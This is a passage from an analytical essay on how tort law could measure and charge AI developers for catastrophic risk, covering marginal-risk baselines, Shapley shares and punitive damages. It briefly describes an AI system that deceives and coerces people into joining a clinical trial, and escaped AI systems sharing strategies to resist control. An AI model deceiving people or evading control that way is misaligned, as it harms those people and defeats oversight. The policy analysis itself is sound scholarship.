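- They can switch to it easily. This is probably true in most cases, but moving from a chatbot to an open-weight model can require more computing power and technical skill.
- They gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because different models have different strengths.

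If any of these conditions fails, weaker safeguards increase the risk, but the list doesn't show by how much. A few attackers who don't know about a rival's model might add very little to the total risk. The conditions also cover only misuse, not accidents or the danger that a second model might escape control.

### How standards can fall

Even companies that make these comparisons accurately could lower the industry's standards. This could happen gradually, through small reductions that each look harmless alone, much as a series of releases can raise a post-AI baseline. It could also happen suddenly. Suppose five developers each block 90 percent of dangerous requests, and one cuts its rate to 50 percent. If the other four only had to stay more protective than that developer, they could all cut their rates to 51 percent. If that developer later dropped to 30 percent, the others could drop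 to 31 percent.

OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk could prevent this, but only if the company estimates the risk well. Each of the four developers might reason that relaxing its own safeguards makes little difference because attackers can already use the least protected model. That reasoning is weaker if many attackers don't know about that model, or if all four developers relax their safeguards and leave attackers with more tools to combine.

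A company can also start such a decline without meaning to match anyone. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta weighed benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. Meta might therefore accept more risk from a release that it expected to bring large benefits. A competitor that considered only the risk could then count Meta's model as part of the baseline and relax its own safeguards, even if its own model offered smaller benefits.

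Lowering a safeguard creates legal risk too. Williams and colleagues observe that once a company has recognised a danger and installed protection against it, it will struggle to argue later that the danger was unforeseeable. The plaintiff may also have an unusually well-documented untaken precaution to point to, since the company's own records would show what the safeguard cost and how many dangerous requests it blocked, and its public announcement would show why it removed the safeguard. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a rival's carelessness would not be enough to excuse the company.

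### Best, typical and worst practice

"What other developers do" can mean several things when their precautions differ. Suppose the most careful rival in the example has a full misuse filter but weak vetting, while the least careful has even weaker protections than the defendant. The table shows the yearly chance of a catastrophe if the defendant had copied each rival's precautions and everyone else's conduct had stayed the same.

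| Whose precautions the developer copies | Yearly chance per 10,000 | Added risk against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Least careful rival | 21 | −$100 million |
| Typical rival | 19 | $100 million |
| Most careful rival | 16 | $400 million |
| Nobody's: it takes reasonable care | 14 | $600 million |

The defendant seems to have made the world safer when compared with its least careful rival. Competitor clauses tend to encourage this comparison, because a single developer with weak safeguards can trigger them. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than that developer limits how far its safeguards can weaken, but the worst practice sets that limit.

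Typical practice is closest to what courts mean by custom. One reckless company can't shift it as easily, but it still reflects whatever mistakes most companies share. The most careful rival usually provides better evidence of what is feasible, but a court can't assume that best practice equals reasonable care. In the table, best practice falls short of reasonable care by $200 million a year. If the most careful rival had instead taken all three precautions in the earlier example, copying it would have required more precautions than reasonable care does.

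European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as existing ones. "Globally" means overall, so greater risk in one part of the system can be acceptable if another part is safer. A railway introducing a new signalling system, for instance, would have to show that the system is no more dangerous overall than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB as an example of marginal risk in another industry.

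Like competitor clauses, this principle compares a new system with existing ones. Unlike them, it sets a minimum level of safety for new systems and doesn't permit anyone to make an existing system more dangerous. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Applying the principle to AI could still let the total risk rise. A new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so equal safety keeps the total risk about the same, but a new AI model usually joins the models already in use and can raise the total even if it is only as dangerous as each of them. The principle also works best when the existing systems are acceptably safe, which their accident records help to show. Frontier models have much shorter records, which provide very little evidence about the risk of the worst catastrophes.

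### Whether AI developers have a settled practice

All these comparisons assume that someone can describe what developers ordinarily do. Their published safety policies have common components. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, identifies those that recur across twelve policies, beginning with thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks and require new safeguards. A developer without such thresholds would depart from common practice among companies that publish these policies.

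The contents of the frameworks vary much more. Only about half of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues counted referred to competitors' models, and those that did used them for different purposes. The thresholds also use different baselines. Amazon compared its models with tools such as internet search, while one OpenAI threshold uses the tools of 2021 and one Anthropic threshold uses the AI models of 2023. Two companies with the same kind of threshold could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

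Security standards vary in a similar way. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of the April 2026 revision, reports that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to a level it calls 2+. This is the second level of a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For models that could help experts create new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry aim for roughly RAND's fourth level, but it doesn't commit to reaching that level on its own. These figures don't rank the two companies, because their thresholds differ, but they show how hard it would be to state a single industry standard for security.

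Anthropic's recommendation could also help a plaintiff argue that the industry's custom is inadequate, since a leading developer has published a higher standard for keeping catastrophic risk low. The company could reply that its recommendations describe what everyone should do together, and that the burden of taking the same steps alone might outweigh the benefit. The court would then have to estimate how much each step would have reduced the risk while rivals carried on as before. The plaintiff could use the recommendation to identify a precaution, but not to make that estimate.

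Published policies are also imperfect evidence of conduct, because a company may do more or less than it promises. According to GovAI's commentary, Anthropic's new reports are valuable for their transparency but still rely largely on the company's own account. The assessment of Google DeepMind's framework similarly finds that the framework depends on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. A court would need internal records and testimony from several companies to establish what they actually did, including rivals that aren't parties to the case and have reasons to keep their safeguards secret.

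The result of this comparison could also change within months. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta revised theirs in April. A court would have to reconstruct the industry's practice at the time the model was released. In *The T.J. Hooper*, two courts disagreed about whether tugs ordinarily carried radios, a much simpler question than how well several AI companies protected their models in a particular month.

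## When several developers create the same risk

Any baseline that holds rivals' conduct fixed can fail when attackers could have got equally good help from another company's model. Each company can say that the catastrophe would have happened anyway, so all of them may be cleared. Such a harm is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. Competitor clauses in safety frameworks apply similar reasoning before any harm occurs.

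### Two developers with nearly interchangeable models

In a separate invented example, there are only two developers, and a catastrophe would again cost $1 trillion. The yearly chance of catastrophe is 5 in 10,000 if neither developer releases a model, 12 in 10,000 if either developer releases one alone, and 13 in 10,000 if both do. The second model adds only 1 in 10,000 because most attackers need only one model.

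Given the other's release, each developer raised the chance by just 1 in 10,000, or $100 million a year in expected harm. But together they raised it from 5 to 13 in 10,000, or $800 million a year, so adding the two increments accounts for only $200 million and leaves $600 million attributed to neither developer. Treating each developer as if it had released first overcounts the harm, because each would then have raised the chance by 7 in 10,000, for a total of $1.4 billion a year.

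Assigning risk by the actual release dates would give the right total, since 7 and 1 add up to 8. But it would assign one developer seven times as much risk as the other for the same conduct, perhaps because that developer released a week earlier.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what each participant adds over every possible order. With two developers there are two orders. Each developer adds 7 in one and 1 in the other, so its share is 4.

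| How to measure each developer | Added risk for each | Sum for both |
|---|---|---|
| Last, with the rival's model already released | $100 million | $200 million |
| First, with no rival model | $700 million | $1.4 billion |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | $400 million | $800 million |

Shapley shares always add up to the total, and participants who contribute equally get equal shares, so the Shapley value is a way to divide a bill. But expected harm would fall by $100 million, not $400 million, if one developer withdrew, and by $800 million if both did. A regulator deciding whether to stop one release should therefore use the $100 million.

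The shares also depend on who else is in the market. If a third developer released a similar model and the chance stayed at 13, each share would drop to about $267 million, even though the original two had done nothing to become safer. An analyst also has to estimate the risk for every combination of developers, including none, which means four estimates for two developers and 32 for five.

### When a rival's model is hardly an excuse

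The two models in the example are close substitutes. Other risks are nearly independent, so a rival's presence barely changes how much risk a developer adds. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss-of-control event. If a second model independently has the same chance, the chance of at least one such event is 1.99 percent. The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would have added alone.

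Real models may not fail independently. Developers use similar technology, and if a shared flaw would make two models fail in the same circumstances, the second might add almost no risk. The models could also make each other more dangerous. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control, in which case two models could be more than twice as dangerous as one. A developer that cites its rivals' models to argue that its own adds little risk therefore has to show that the models are substitutes with respect to the particular danger being assessed.

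This distinction helps with an online dispute about whether marginal risk excuses unacceptable conduct. The critic who counted three to ten frontier developers compares them to laboratories that experiment on dangerous viruses. Suppose a laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and it then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. The critic is right that the other laboratory's carelessness doesn't make this conduct acceptable. Marginal risk, correctly calculated, doesn't excuse it either, because the two risks are roughly independent and the first laboratory still adds about 0.99 percentage points to the monthly chance of a pandemic.

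A commenter replied with a harder case, in which three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and its system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned well enough not to kill everyone. The chance of extinction is 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two, and 89.28 percent with three. The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total, and most of the risk exists even with just one developer.

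The critic accepted that dividing the total risk by the number of developers overstates marginal risk when the harm is overdetermined, and said the division works better when the risk is small. But the commenter's example doesn't make the third developer's conduct acceptable, because with eight billion people alive, 2.88 percentage points of risk means about 230 million expected deaths. Each developer's Shapley value would be 29.76 percentage points.

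Another commenter objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI by saying their marginal risk is small, and that developers instead believe their participation improves the odds of a good future. The critic answered that they were criticizing the concept's role in AI policy, not anyone's private reasons. The critic also objected that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation. The commenter with the three-developer example agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility that developers could coordinate. If the three could agree to stop, they would be choosing between a risk of 89.28 percent and a risk of zero, and no single developer's increment measures that difference.

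### How tort law handles more than one sufficient cause

Courts faced this problem in *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), where sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The court treated the railway as a cause even though the other fire would have done all the damage by itself. *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) explains that section 27 of the *Restatement (Third)* adopts this approach. If several acts occur and each alone would have caused the physical harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause.

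A comment on section 27 extends the rule to acts that would not have been enough alone. For example, three people independently lean on a parked car, and it rolls off a cliff. Any two of them could have moved it, but one could not, so no single push was necessary or sufficient. The *Restatement* still treats each push as a cause. Stapleton's *Factual Causation* describes a test that explains this result. An act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of the actual facts that was sufficient for the outcome. Each push passes because it and a second push would have moved the car, while the second push alone would not.

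Williams and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI companies. They imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine could argue that protecting the worker would have made no difference because the other four failed to protect him. Some courts would still hold each mine liable. Williams and colleagues consider such liability a real risk for AI companies that weaken their safeguards because competitors have, though they don't offer a full legal analysis.

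Section 27 fits a catastrophe in which attackers got everything they needed from each of two models. It fits less well if they used one model and would have turned to the other only if the first had refused, because the second model contributed nothing to the catastrophe. The section's words "at the same time" could also matter. If switching would have delayed the attack by a year, the first developer's carelessness at least made the harm happen sooner.

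These exceptions are also narrower than they may sound. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts chose the ordinary but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The ordinary test works in most cases with several causes because each cause was necessary for the harm.

### Dividing the loss among many contributors

A court can find that a defendant contributed to a harm without making the defendant pay for all of it. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a man convicted of possessing two images of a child's abuse owed the victim, who sought nearly $3.4 million. Thousands of other people had possessed images of the same victim, and nobody could show that the victim's losses would have been smaller without this one man.

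The court rejected awarding either nothing or the full amount. It told trial judges to set a sum that reflected the defendant's "relative role in the causal process", using evidence such as the number of other offenders and whether the defendant had distributed the images. This serves a similar purpose to a Shapley split, but the court declined to prescribe a formula. The court was interpreting a criminal restitution statute, and it warned against carrying tort law's special causation rules too far in that setting.

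The opinion quotes a rule from a tort treatise that would help a plaintiff in the two-developer example. Under that rule, each defendant counts as a cause if the defendants' combined conduct was a but-for cause and applying the but-for test to each one separately would clear them all. Suppose both releases were careless and reasonable care would have removed all the risk they added. After an unexplained catastrophe, the probability that care by one developer alone would have prevented it is 1 in 13 (about 8 percent), while the probability that care by both would have prevented it is 8 in 13 (about 62 percent). A plaintiff would therefore lose against either developer considered separately but could win against the two together.

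In other cases only one defendant caused the harm, but nobody can tell which. The classic example is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff and one pellet hit him in the eye. The court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his. A tentative draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Torts* limits this shift in the burden of proof to cases where the plaintiff sues everyone whose wrongful conduct created the risk. A plaintiff harmed by an AI system might be unable to do that if some possible sources were foreign companies or anonymous people who had modified open-weight models.

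In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California relaxed that requirement. Judith Sindell developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug marketed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify the one that made her mother's pills. The court let her proceed if she sued companies that together accounted for a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

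The rule depended on all the companies using an identical formula, so that sales were a fair measure of risk. AI models differ in both capabilities and safeguards, so a company with half the users might account for much less than half the danger, and a small developer with no safeguards might account for most of it. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the Supreme Court of California noted that other courts had refused to apply the hunters' rule to asbestos for a similar reason, because some asbestos products are much more toxic than others.

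*Sindell* is still useful for answering the excuse that someone else would have done it. Pharmacists often filled DES prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock, so if one company had left the market, many of its customers would have received the same drug from another. Compared with a market where the other companies kept selling, each company might have added almost no risk. The court instead measured each company's responsibility by what it had sold. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay even when it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury.

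### Whether these rules cover risk without harm

Some of these doctrines come close to imposing liability for risk itself. In *Rutherford*, the court held that a cancer patient could prove causation by showing that a company's asbestos contributed substantially to the total dose, and so to the risk of cancer, without having to show that the company's fibres started the tumour. New York's highest court went further for DES. According to LexPlug's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*, a summary of the 1989 case, the court based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large. A company had to pay even if it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question.

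In each of these cases, though, somebody was already ill. Under the American Law Institute's draft, a court can impose liability only if tortious conduct was a factual cause of physical harm, and section 27 covers only acts that would have caused such harm. Courts could therefore use these rules to divide responsibility after a catastrophe, but the rules don't authorise them to hold developers liable for one that hasn't happened.

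The gap has a theoretical explanation. Robertson (2009) contrasts economists, who can largely do without causation, with scholars who see tort law as a way to right wrongs between particular people and therefore consider causation essential. An economist could justify charging two developers for $800 million of added risk before anyone was hurt, while those scholars would first need to identify a victim.

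### Rivals as they behave or as they should behave

The remaining choice is whether the baseline should contain rivals as they actually behave or as they ought to behave. In the two-developer example, suppose again that reasonable care would have removed all the risk each release added. If the baseline contains the rival's actual careless release, a developer's own carelessness added a risk of 1 in 10,000, or $100 million a year. If it contains a careful rival, the same carelessness added 7 in 10,000, or $700 million a year.

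The usual negligence comparison takes other people, including careless rivals, as they are. Stapleton cites an Australian case in which a gunman shot two restaurant customers, who claimed that the restaurant had too few security staff. The court asked whether more staff would have deterred that particular gunman, who was bent on revenge, rather than a reasonable person.

However, there is a good reason to depart from that approach when a second wrongdoer's conduct would have caused the same harm. Both wrongdoers owe the victim careful treatment, and neither should be able to reduce what it owes by pointing to the other's breach. Stapleton draws a related distinction between contributing to an outcome and causing legal damage. Suppose five members of a club's committee vote to expel someone when three votes would have been enough. If three of the votes were proper, a fourth member who voted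 improperly contributed to the expulsion but caused no legal damage, because the person would have been expelled even if everyone had behaved properly.

For the two developers, this means the careless developer's added risk can depend on whether its rival was careless too. Suppose the rival had taken reasonable care and its model still raised the chance to 12, because no worthwhile precaution would have lowered it. The baseline would then be 12 even with an ideally behaved rival, and the careless developer would have added $100 million instead of $700 million, although the attackers' options are the same in both cases.

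American law hasn't settled how much a defendant owes when an innocent cause was also sufficient to cause the harm. Kohn reported in 2022 that the American Law Institute was debating whether to bar recovery in such cases. Under the draft that followed, as Sebok describes it in *Damages* (2024), both defendants can owe damages if two wrongful causes operate simultaneously, but the draft takes no position on cases where one cause was innocent.

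The draft does distinguish between wrongful and innocent causes when they occur in sequence. Sebok imagines a basketball player with five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends the player's career, and a year later a doctor's malpractice would have ended it anyway. Under the draft the cyclist owes $5 million, but if a natural event would have ended the career instead of the malpractice, the cyclist would owe only $1 million. Sebok doesn't see why the cyclist should owe more because the second event was somebody's fault. One answer is that the doctor doesn't have to pay for a career that was already over, so if the cyclist paid for only one year, the player would bear a $4 million loss even though either person's negligence would have been enough to cause it.

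That answer works for compensation because the player collects the $5 million only once. It works less well for a separate charge on each developer's added risk. If a court calculated each developer's charge as though the other had been careful, it would collect $1.4 billion from the two developers for $800 million of added risk.

Assuming that rivals are careful can also make a charge too small. Suppose attackers needed both models, so that the chance was 5 in 10,000 with either alone and 13 in 10,000 with both. If each developer's baseline included a careful rival, neither would have added any risk. If it included the actual rival, each would have added $800 million, for a total of $1.6 billion. The Shapley value would again assign $400 million to each.

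## How the baseline changes the damages and the developer's incentives

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes charging developers early for catastrophic risk, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Under the proposal, courts could award these damages even if nobody at the company was malicious or reckless. Ramakrishnan cites a later version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027.

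In a post explaining the calculation, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer is lucky that the system revealed its misalignment this way rather than in a catastrophe. If training and deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, spread over the cases related to that risk.

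### Weil's formula

The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct for which nobody could practically collect compensation. Weil also calls this the uninsurable risk.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct for which victims could collect compensation.
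- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average of these elasticities over all the compensable harms.

Suppose the developer in the invented example is strictly liable and the whole $1 trillion catastrophe is uninsurable. The deployment adds $800 million a year of uninsurable risk and causes $20 million a year of smaller harms that victims can sue over. A plaintiff who lost $2 million suffered a tenth of the year's smaller harms, so they would receive $80 million in punitive damages with an average elasticity, or $40 million with half the average elasticity. Punitive damages across all the year's cases would total $800 million on average.

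Courts would have to decide where uninsurable harm begins. Weil used a $1 trillion threshold in the paper, but told Filan that courts should start lower and let developers prove they can insure against more. A developer that could buy $100 billion of cover would pay only compensatory damages for harms up to that size.

Jurors would estimate N as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system, using the information the developer had or should have had. They shouldn't raise the estimate just because someone was hurt. But Weil told Filan that the way a system fails can be evidence of what its developer should have known.

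Other scholars have proposed going further and paying people for being exposed to a risk, whether or not it ever injures them (described in Ben-Shahar 1997, *Causation and Forseeability*). This could give companies good incentives, but it could also lead to many lawsuits, and each person's award might be too small to be worth suing for. Weil's version awards damages only after an actual injury, so there are fewer plaintiffs and much larger awards.

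### Linking the small harm to the large one

Under Weil's proposal, the award depends on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large one. Suppose criminals use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and the full misuse filter would have stopped them. In the example, the filter halves the deployment's added catastrophic risk, from 8 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. If it would also halve the losses from attacks like this one, the elasticity is 1. Suppose instead that the model falsely accuses a local politician of a crime. Blocking answers about that politician would have prevented the injury without reducing catastrophic risk, so the elasticity is zero and the politician receives only compensatory damages.

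The punitive damages thus depend on a precaution the developer did not take. A plaintiff has to identify such a precaution to calculate these damages, even under strict liability, where proving the developer liable doesn't require identifying one.

The link also discourages developers from reducing only the smaller harms. If the developer halved those harms to $10 million without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, it would owe $80 in punitive damages for every dollar of compensation instead of $40, and its expected punitive damages would still total $800 million. If it halved the catastrophic risk instead, it would save $400 million.

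But Weil acknowledges that if a developer eliminated the small harms completely, it would pay no punitive damages, however much catastrophic risk remained, because there would be no plaintiffs. Making the small harms difficult to trace could have a similar effect. Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attackers used if the developer had published the model's weights than if it had provided access through its own servers, which can log what users do.

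### The baseline implied by the formula

N measures the harm that results from the defendant's conduct, so the baseline depends on which conduct makes the defendant liable. Under strict liability, that conduct is training or deploying the model, so the baseline is no deployment and N is $800 million. Under negligence, that conduct is failing to take reasonable care, so N is $600 million, or $400 million if the plaintiff complains only about the missing filter. Weil prefers strict liability and names training and deployment as the key acts, which fits that rule.

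The court must also use the same baseline for CT. Reasonable care would have removed three quarters of the catastrophic risk that the deployment added. Suppose it would also have prevented $15 million of the $20 million in smaller harms. Under negligence, the court should divide $600 million by $15 million, which again gives $40 of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation. The plaintiff who lost $2 million because of the developer's carelessness still receives $80 million in punitive damages. The developer pays less overall because the victims of the other $5 million of harm recover nothing. If the court mistakenly divided by $20 million, successful plaintiffs would receive only $30 per dollar of compensation, and the developer would pay $450 million in punitive damages instead of $600 million.

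Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate N. For each route to a catastrophe, some tests would estimate the probability that the system could cause it, and others the probability that a capable system would. Weil treats the sum of the expected harms from all the routes as a lower bound, because the tests will miss some routes. But for deliberate misuse the sum could be too high, since testing one model doesn't show what attackers would have done without it. In the example, an evaluator who ignored the risk that would have moved to rivals would overstate N by $200 million.

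In a commentary for LawAI, Weil admits that unrealised catastrophic risk is very hard to estimate, but argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator deciding whether to require a $130 million safeguard has to judge how much risk it would remove. But the regulator doesn't have to predict what would have happened without the deployment, as a court would if it charged the developer for all the risk the deployment added.

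### How much care the developer would take

Suppose the formula works as intended, so the developer expects to pay punitive damages equal to its added risk. This example ignores compensatory damages, which are small by comparison. The developer can keep its current precautions, copy its rivals' weaker filter for $5 million a year, or install the full filter for $20 million. Adding the stronger vetting to the full filter brings the cost to $150 million, and adding the third step brings it to $450 million. The developer chooses the option with the lowest total of precaution costs and expected liability. It gets no refund if its risk is below the baseline.

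| Yearly chance per 10,000 | Cost of care | Total, no-deployment baseline (12) | Total, reasonable-care baseline (14) | Total, industry baseline (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0 | $800 million | $600 million | $100 million |
| 19 | $5 million | $705 million | $505 million | $5 million |
| 16 | $20 million | $420 million | $220 million | $20 million |
| 14 | $150 million | $350 million | $150 million | $150 million |
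| 13 | $450 million | $550 million | $450 million | $450 million |

Under the no-deployment and reasonable-care baselines, the developer stops at 14, the level that reasonable care requires. Its total is $350 million under the no-deployment baseline and $150 million under the reasonable-care baseline. Under the industry baseline, it copies its rivals' filter, spends $5 million and stops at 19. Installing the full filter would cost another $15 million and avert $300 million of expected harm, but the developer would not have to pay for any of that harm.

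The reason is simple algebra. While the developer's risk is above the baseline, its total is

cost of care + (actual probability − baseline probability) × loss

The baseline is a constant in this expression. Lowering it by 2 in 10,000 adds $200 million to the cost of every option, so the cheapest option stays the same. A fixed baseline at or below the risk under reasonable care therefore doesn't change how much care the developer chooses to take. It affects only how much the developer pays and whether it decides to release. Ben-Shahar reports that Shavell similarly concluded that, under strict liability, defendants take too little care if they are exempt from harms they could have prevented, but charging them for harms they couldn't have prevented doesn't make them take too much.

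A baseline above the risk under reasonable care weakens the developer's incentive because liability reaches zero before the risk falls to the reasonable-care level. In the example, the developer would stop buying the stronger vetting once the baseline rose above 14.7 in 10,000, since the vetting would then save it less than $130 million. If precautions came in very small steps, any baseline above 14 would reduce care. Courts don't pay defendants for being unusually safe, but the problem would disappear if they paid developers for bringing their risk below the baseline. A developer judged against the industry baseline would then receive $500 million for getting down to 14, so spending $150 million to get there would be worthwhile.

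The no-deployment baseline can also be too high. If half the risk from this developer's users would have moved to rivals, the chance without the developer would be 15 in 10,000, which is higher than the chance with a careful release. The developer would install the full filter and leave the chance at 16 in 10,000, for a total cost of $120 million. It would not add the vetting, which costs $130 million and averts $200 million of harm, because it would pay for only half of that harm if it skipped the vetting. A court that wanted to preserve the incentive to vet would have to use the reasonable-care baseline here, even for a strictly liable developer.

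Splitting joint damages among developers creates a different problem. If a court added up the risk from four developers and charged each of them a quarter of the total damages, the vetting would reduce the total by $200 million but this developer's share by only $50 million, so the developer would again stop at 16. Ben-Shahar describes the same objection to market-share liability, under which a company pays the full cost of its own precautions but shares the savings with its competitors.

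### The bill and the decision to release

The $200 million difference between the totals under the no-deployment and reasonable-care baselines is residual risk, and it can determine whether the developer releases the model. For example, the developer would release the model worth $250 million a year under the reasonable-care baseline but not under the no-deployment baseline. Under the industry baseline, the developer would release it with the weaker filter and make $245 million if customers paid the model's full value, while society as a whole would lose $455 million.

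Under a baseline without modern AI, the developer would also pay for the $700 million of risk that its rivals would have created anyway. It would still stop at 14, but its total would be $1.05 billion instead of $350 million. The developer would therefore lose $50 million even on a model worth $1 billion a year, although releasing that model carefully would leave society $650 million better off.

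Shavell calls liability this broad "crushing". In Ben-Shahar's example, a car manufacturer has to pay for accidents caused by bad roads. No change in the car's design would prevent those accidents, so the manufacturer makes fewer cars instead of safer ones. Negligence law avoids this if it works perfectly, because a manufacturer that takes due care then pays nothing, however broadly courts define the harm that careless manufacturers must pay for.

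### Whether liability ends gradually or suddenly

A court could use a negligence test to decide whether a developer is liable, then charge a careless one for all the risk its release added, including the part that reasonable care wouldn't have removed. A developer that reduced the chance of catastrophe to 14.1 in 10,000, just short of reasonable care, would owe $210 million, but at 14 it would owe nothing. With the reasonable-care baseline, it would owe $10 million at 14.1, and its liability would shrink smoothly to zero as the chance fell to 14.

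Economists' models of negligence mostly assumed that liability drops suddenly once care reaches the required level. Ben-Shahar credits Grady, and Kahan in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989), among others, with showing that this assumption doesn't fit the law. In Kahan's example, a stadium should have a ten-foot fence, but its owner builds a nine-foot one. The owner is liable for injuries from balls that cross between nine and ten feet up, but not from balls that would have cleared the proper fence. An owner whose fence was only an inch too short would pay for very few injuries. The requirement of cause in fact therefore makes liability fall gradually as care approaches the required level.

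A developer that knows exactly what the law requires will stop at 14 under either version, but the choice of version matters when the developer isn't sure. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a court will wrongly decide that reasonable care includes the third step, which costs $300 million and averts $100 million of harm. If careless developers had to pay for their absolute risk, a developer that stopped at 14 would owe $1.4 billion if it lost. Its expected liability would be $350 million, which is more than the third step costs, so it would take that wasteful step. If it had to pay only for the harm that the third step would have prevented, it would owe at most $100 million, so it would skip the step even if it were certain to lose in court.

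Gradual liability gives less protection against lenient courts. A developer that stops at 16 saves $130 million by leaving out the vetting and risks a $200 million charge, so it will leave out the vetting if it thinks a court is less than 65 percent likely to require it. If the developer instead risked a $1.6 billion charge for its absolute risk, it would buy the vetting even if it put that likelihood at just over 8 percent.

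So a more realistic account of causation doesn't consistently favour either more care or less. Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, reaches the same conclusion through a different argument, finding that once the Hand formula takes causation into account, negligence law can lead to too much or too little care, depending on the probabilities of other events that affect the harm. Tabbach (2008), in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity*, finds that injurers will still comply with a standard set slightly too high, even if there are small errors in damages. The third step in the example is a much larger mistake, since it costs three times as much as the harm it averts.

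The gradual decline also depends on courts enforcing the causation requirement. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax it when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. If courts applied this rule to every careless AI developer, those developers would also pay damages for catastrophes that care wouldn't have prevented, and the sudden drop would return.

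### Mistakes about the size of the risk

Weil told Filan that jurors don't have to be accurate in each case, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. The example allows for some bias too. Under the no-deployment baseline, the vetting is worth buying if the developer expects to pay at least $65 million for each 1 in 10,000 of added risk. The third step isn't worth buying until that amount reaches $300 million. The correct amount is $100 million, so jurors' errors could, on average, make it 35 percent too low or almost three times as high as it should be without changing how much care the developer takes.

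The decision to release is more sensitive to jurors' errors. If a model were worth $400 million a year, its developer would keep $50 million after paying for precautions and residual risk. If jurors overstated the residual risk by more than a quarter, the developer would abandon a release that benefits society. The reasonable-care baseline avoids this problem because a careful developer pays no damages, but for the same reason it fails to deter releases that do more harm than good.

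Even if errors in damages awards average out to zero, a developer that can't pay the largest awards will pay too little on average. In Ramakrishnan's example of how limited assets distort incentives, a developer worth $5 billion chooses between three safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion disaster. The basic one costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster, the advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 percent, and the comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 percent. Under strict liability, the developer can lose only $5 billion, so its expected costs, including the programme, are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million. It chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society.

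Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here because a developer that takes enough extra precautions avoids liability. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, it would cost the developer $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic programme including expected liability. But the comprehensive programme still wouldn't be worthwhile for the developer, because it costs $190 million more than the basic one and saves at most $50 million in expected liability. Punitive damages in smaller cases could make up the difference.

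Courts can also distort the choice between people and machines. Grady discusses *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a restaurant worker's hand. Because the bottler's employees inspected used bottles closely and repeatedly, the court let the jury infer that one of them had been inattentive. An inspection machine would only have had to be reasonably designed. The bottler could therefore have gained by switching to a machine even if it cost more and missed more defective bottles. An AI developer might similarly switch from employees who review conversations to a less reliable automated monitor.

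### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

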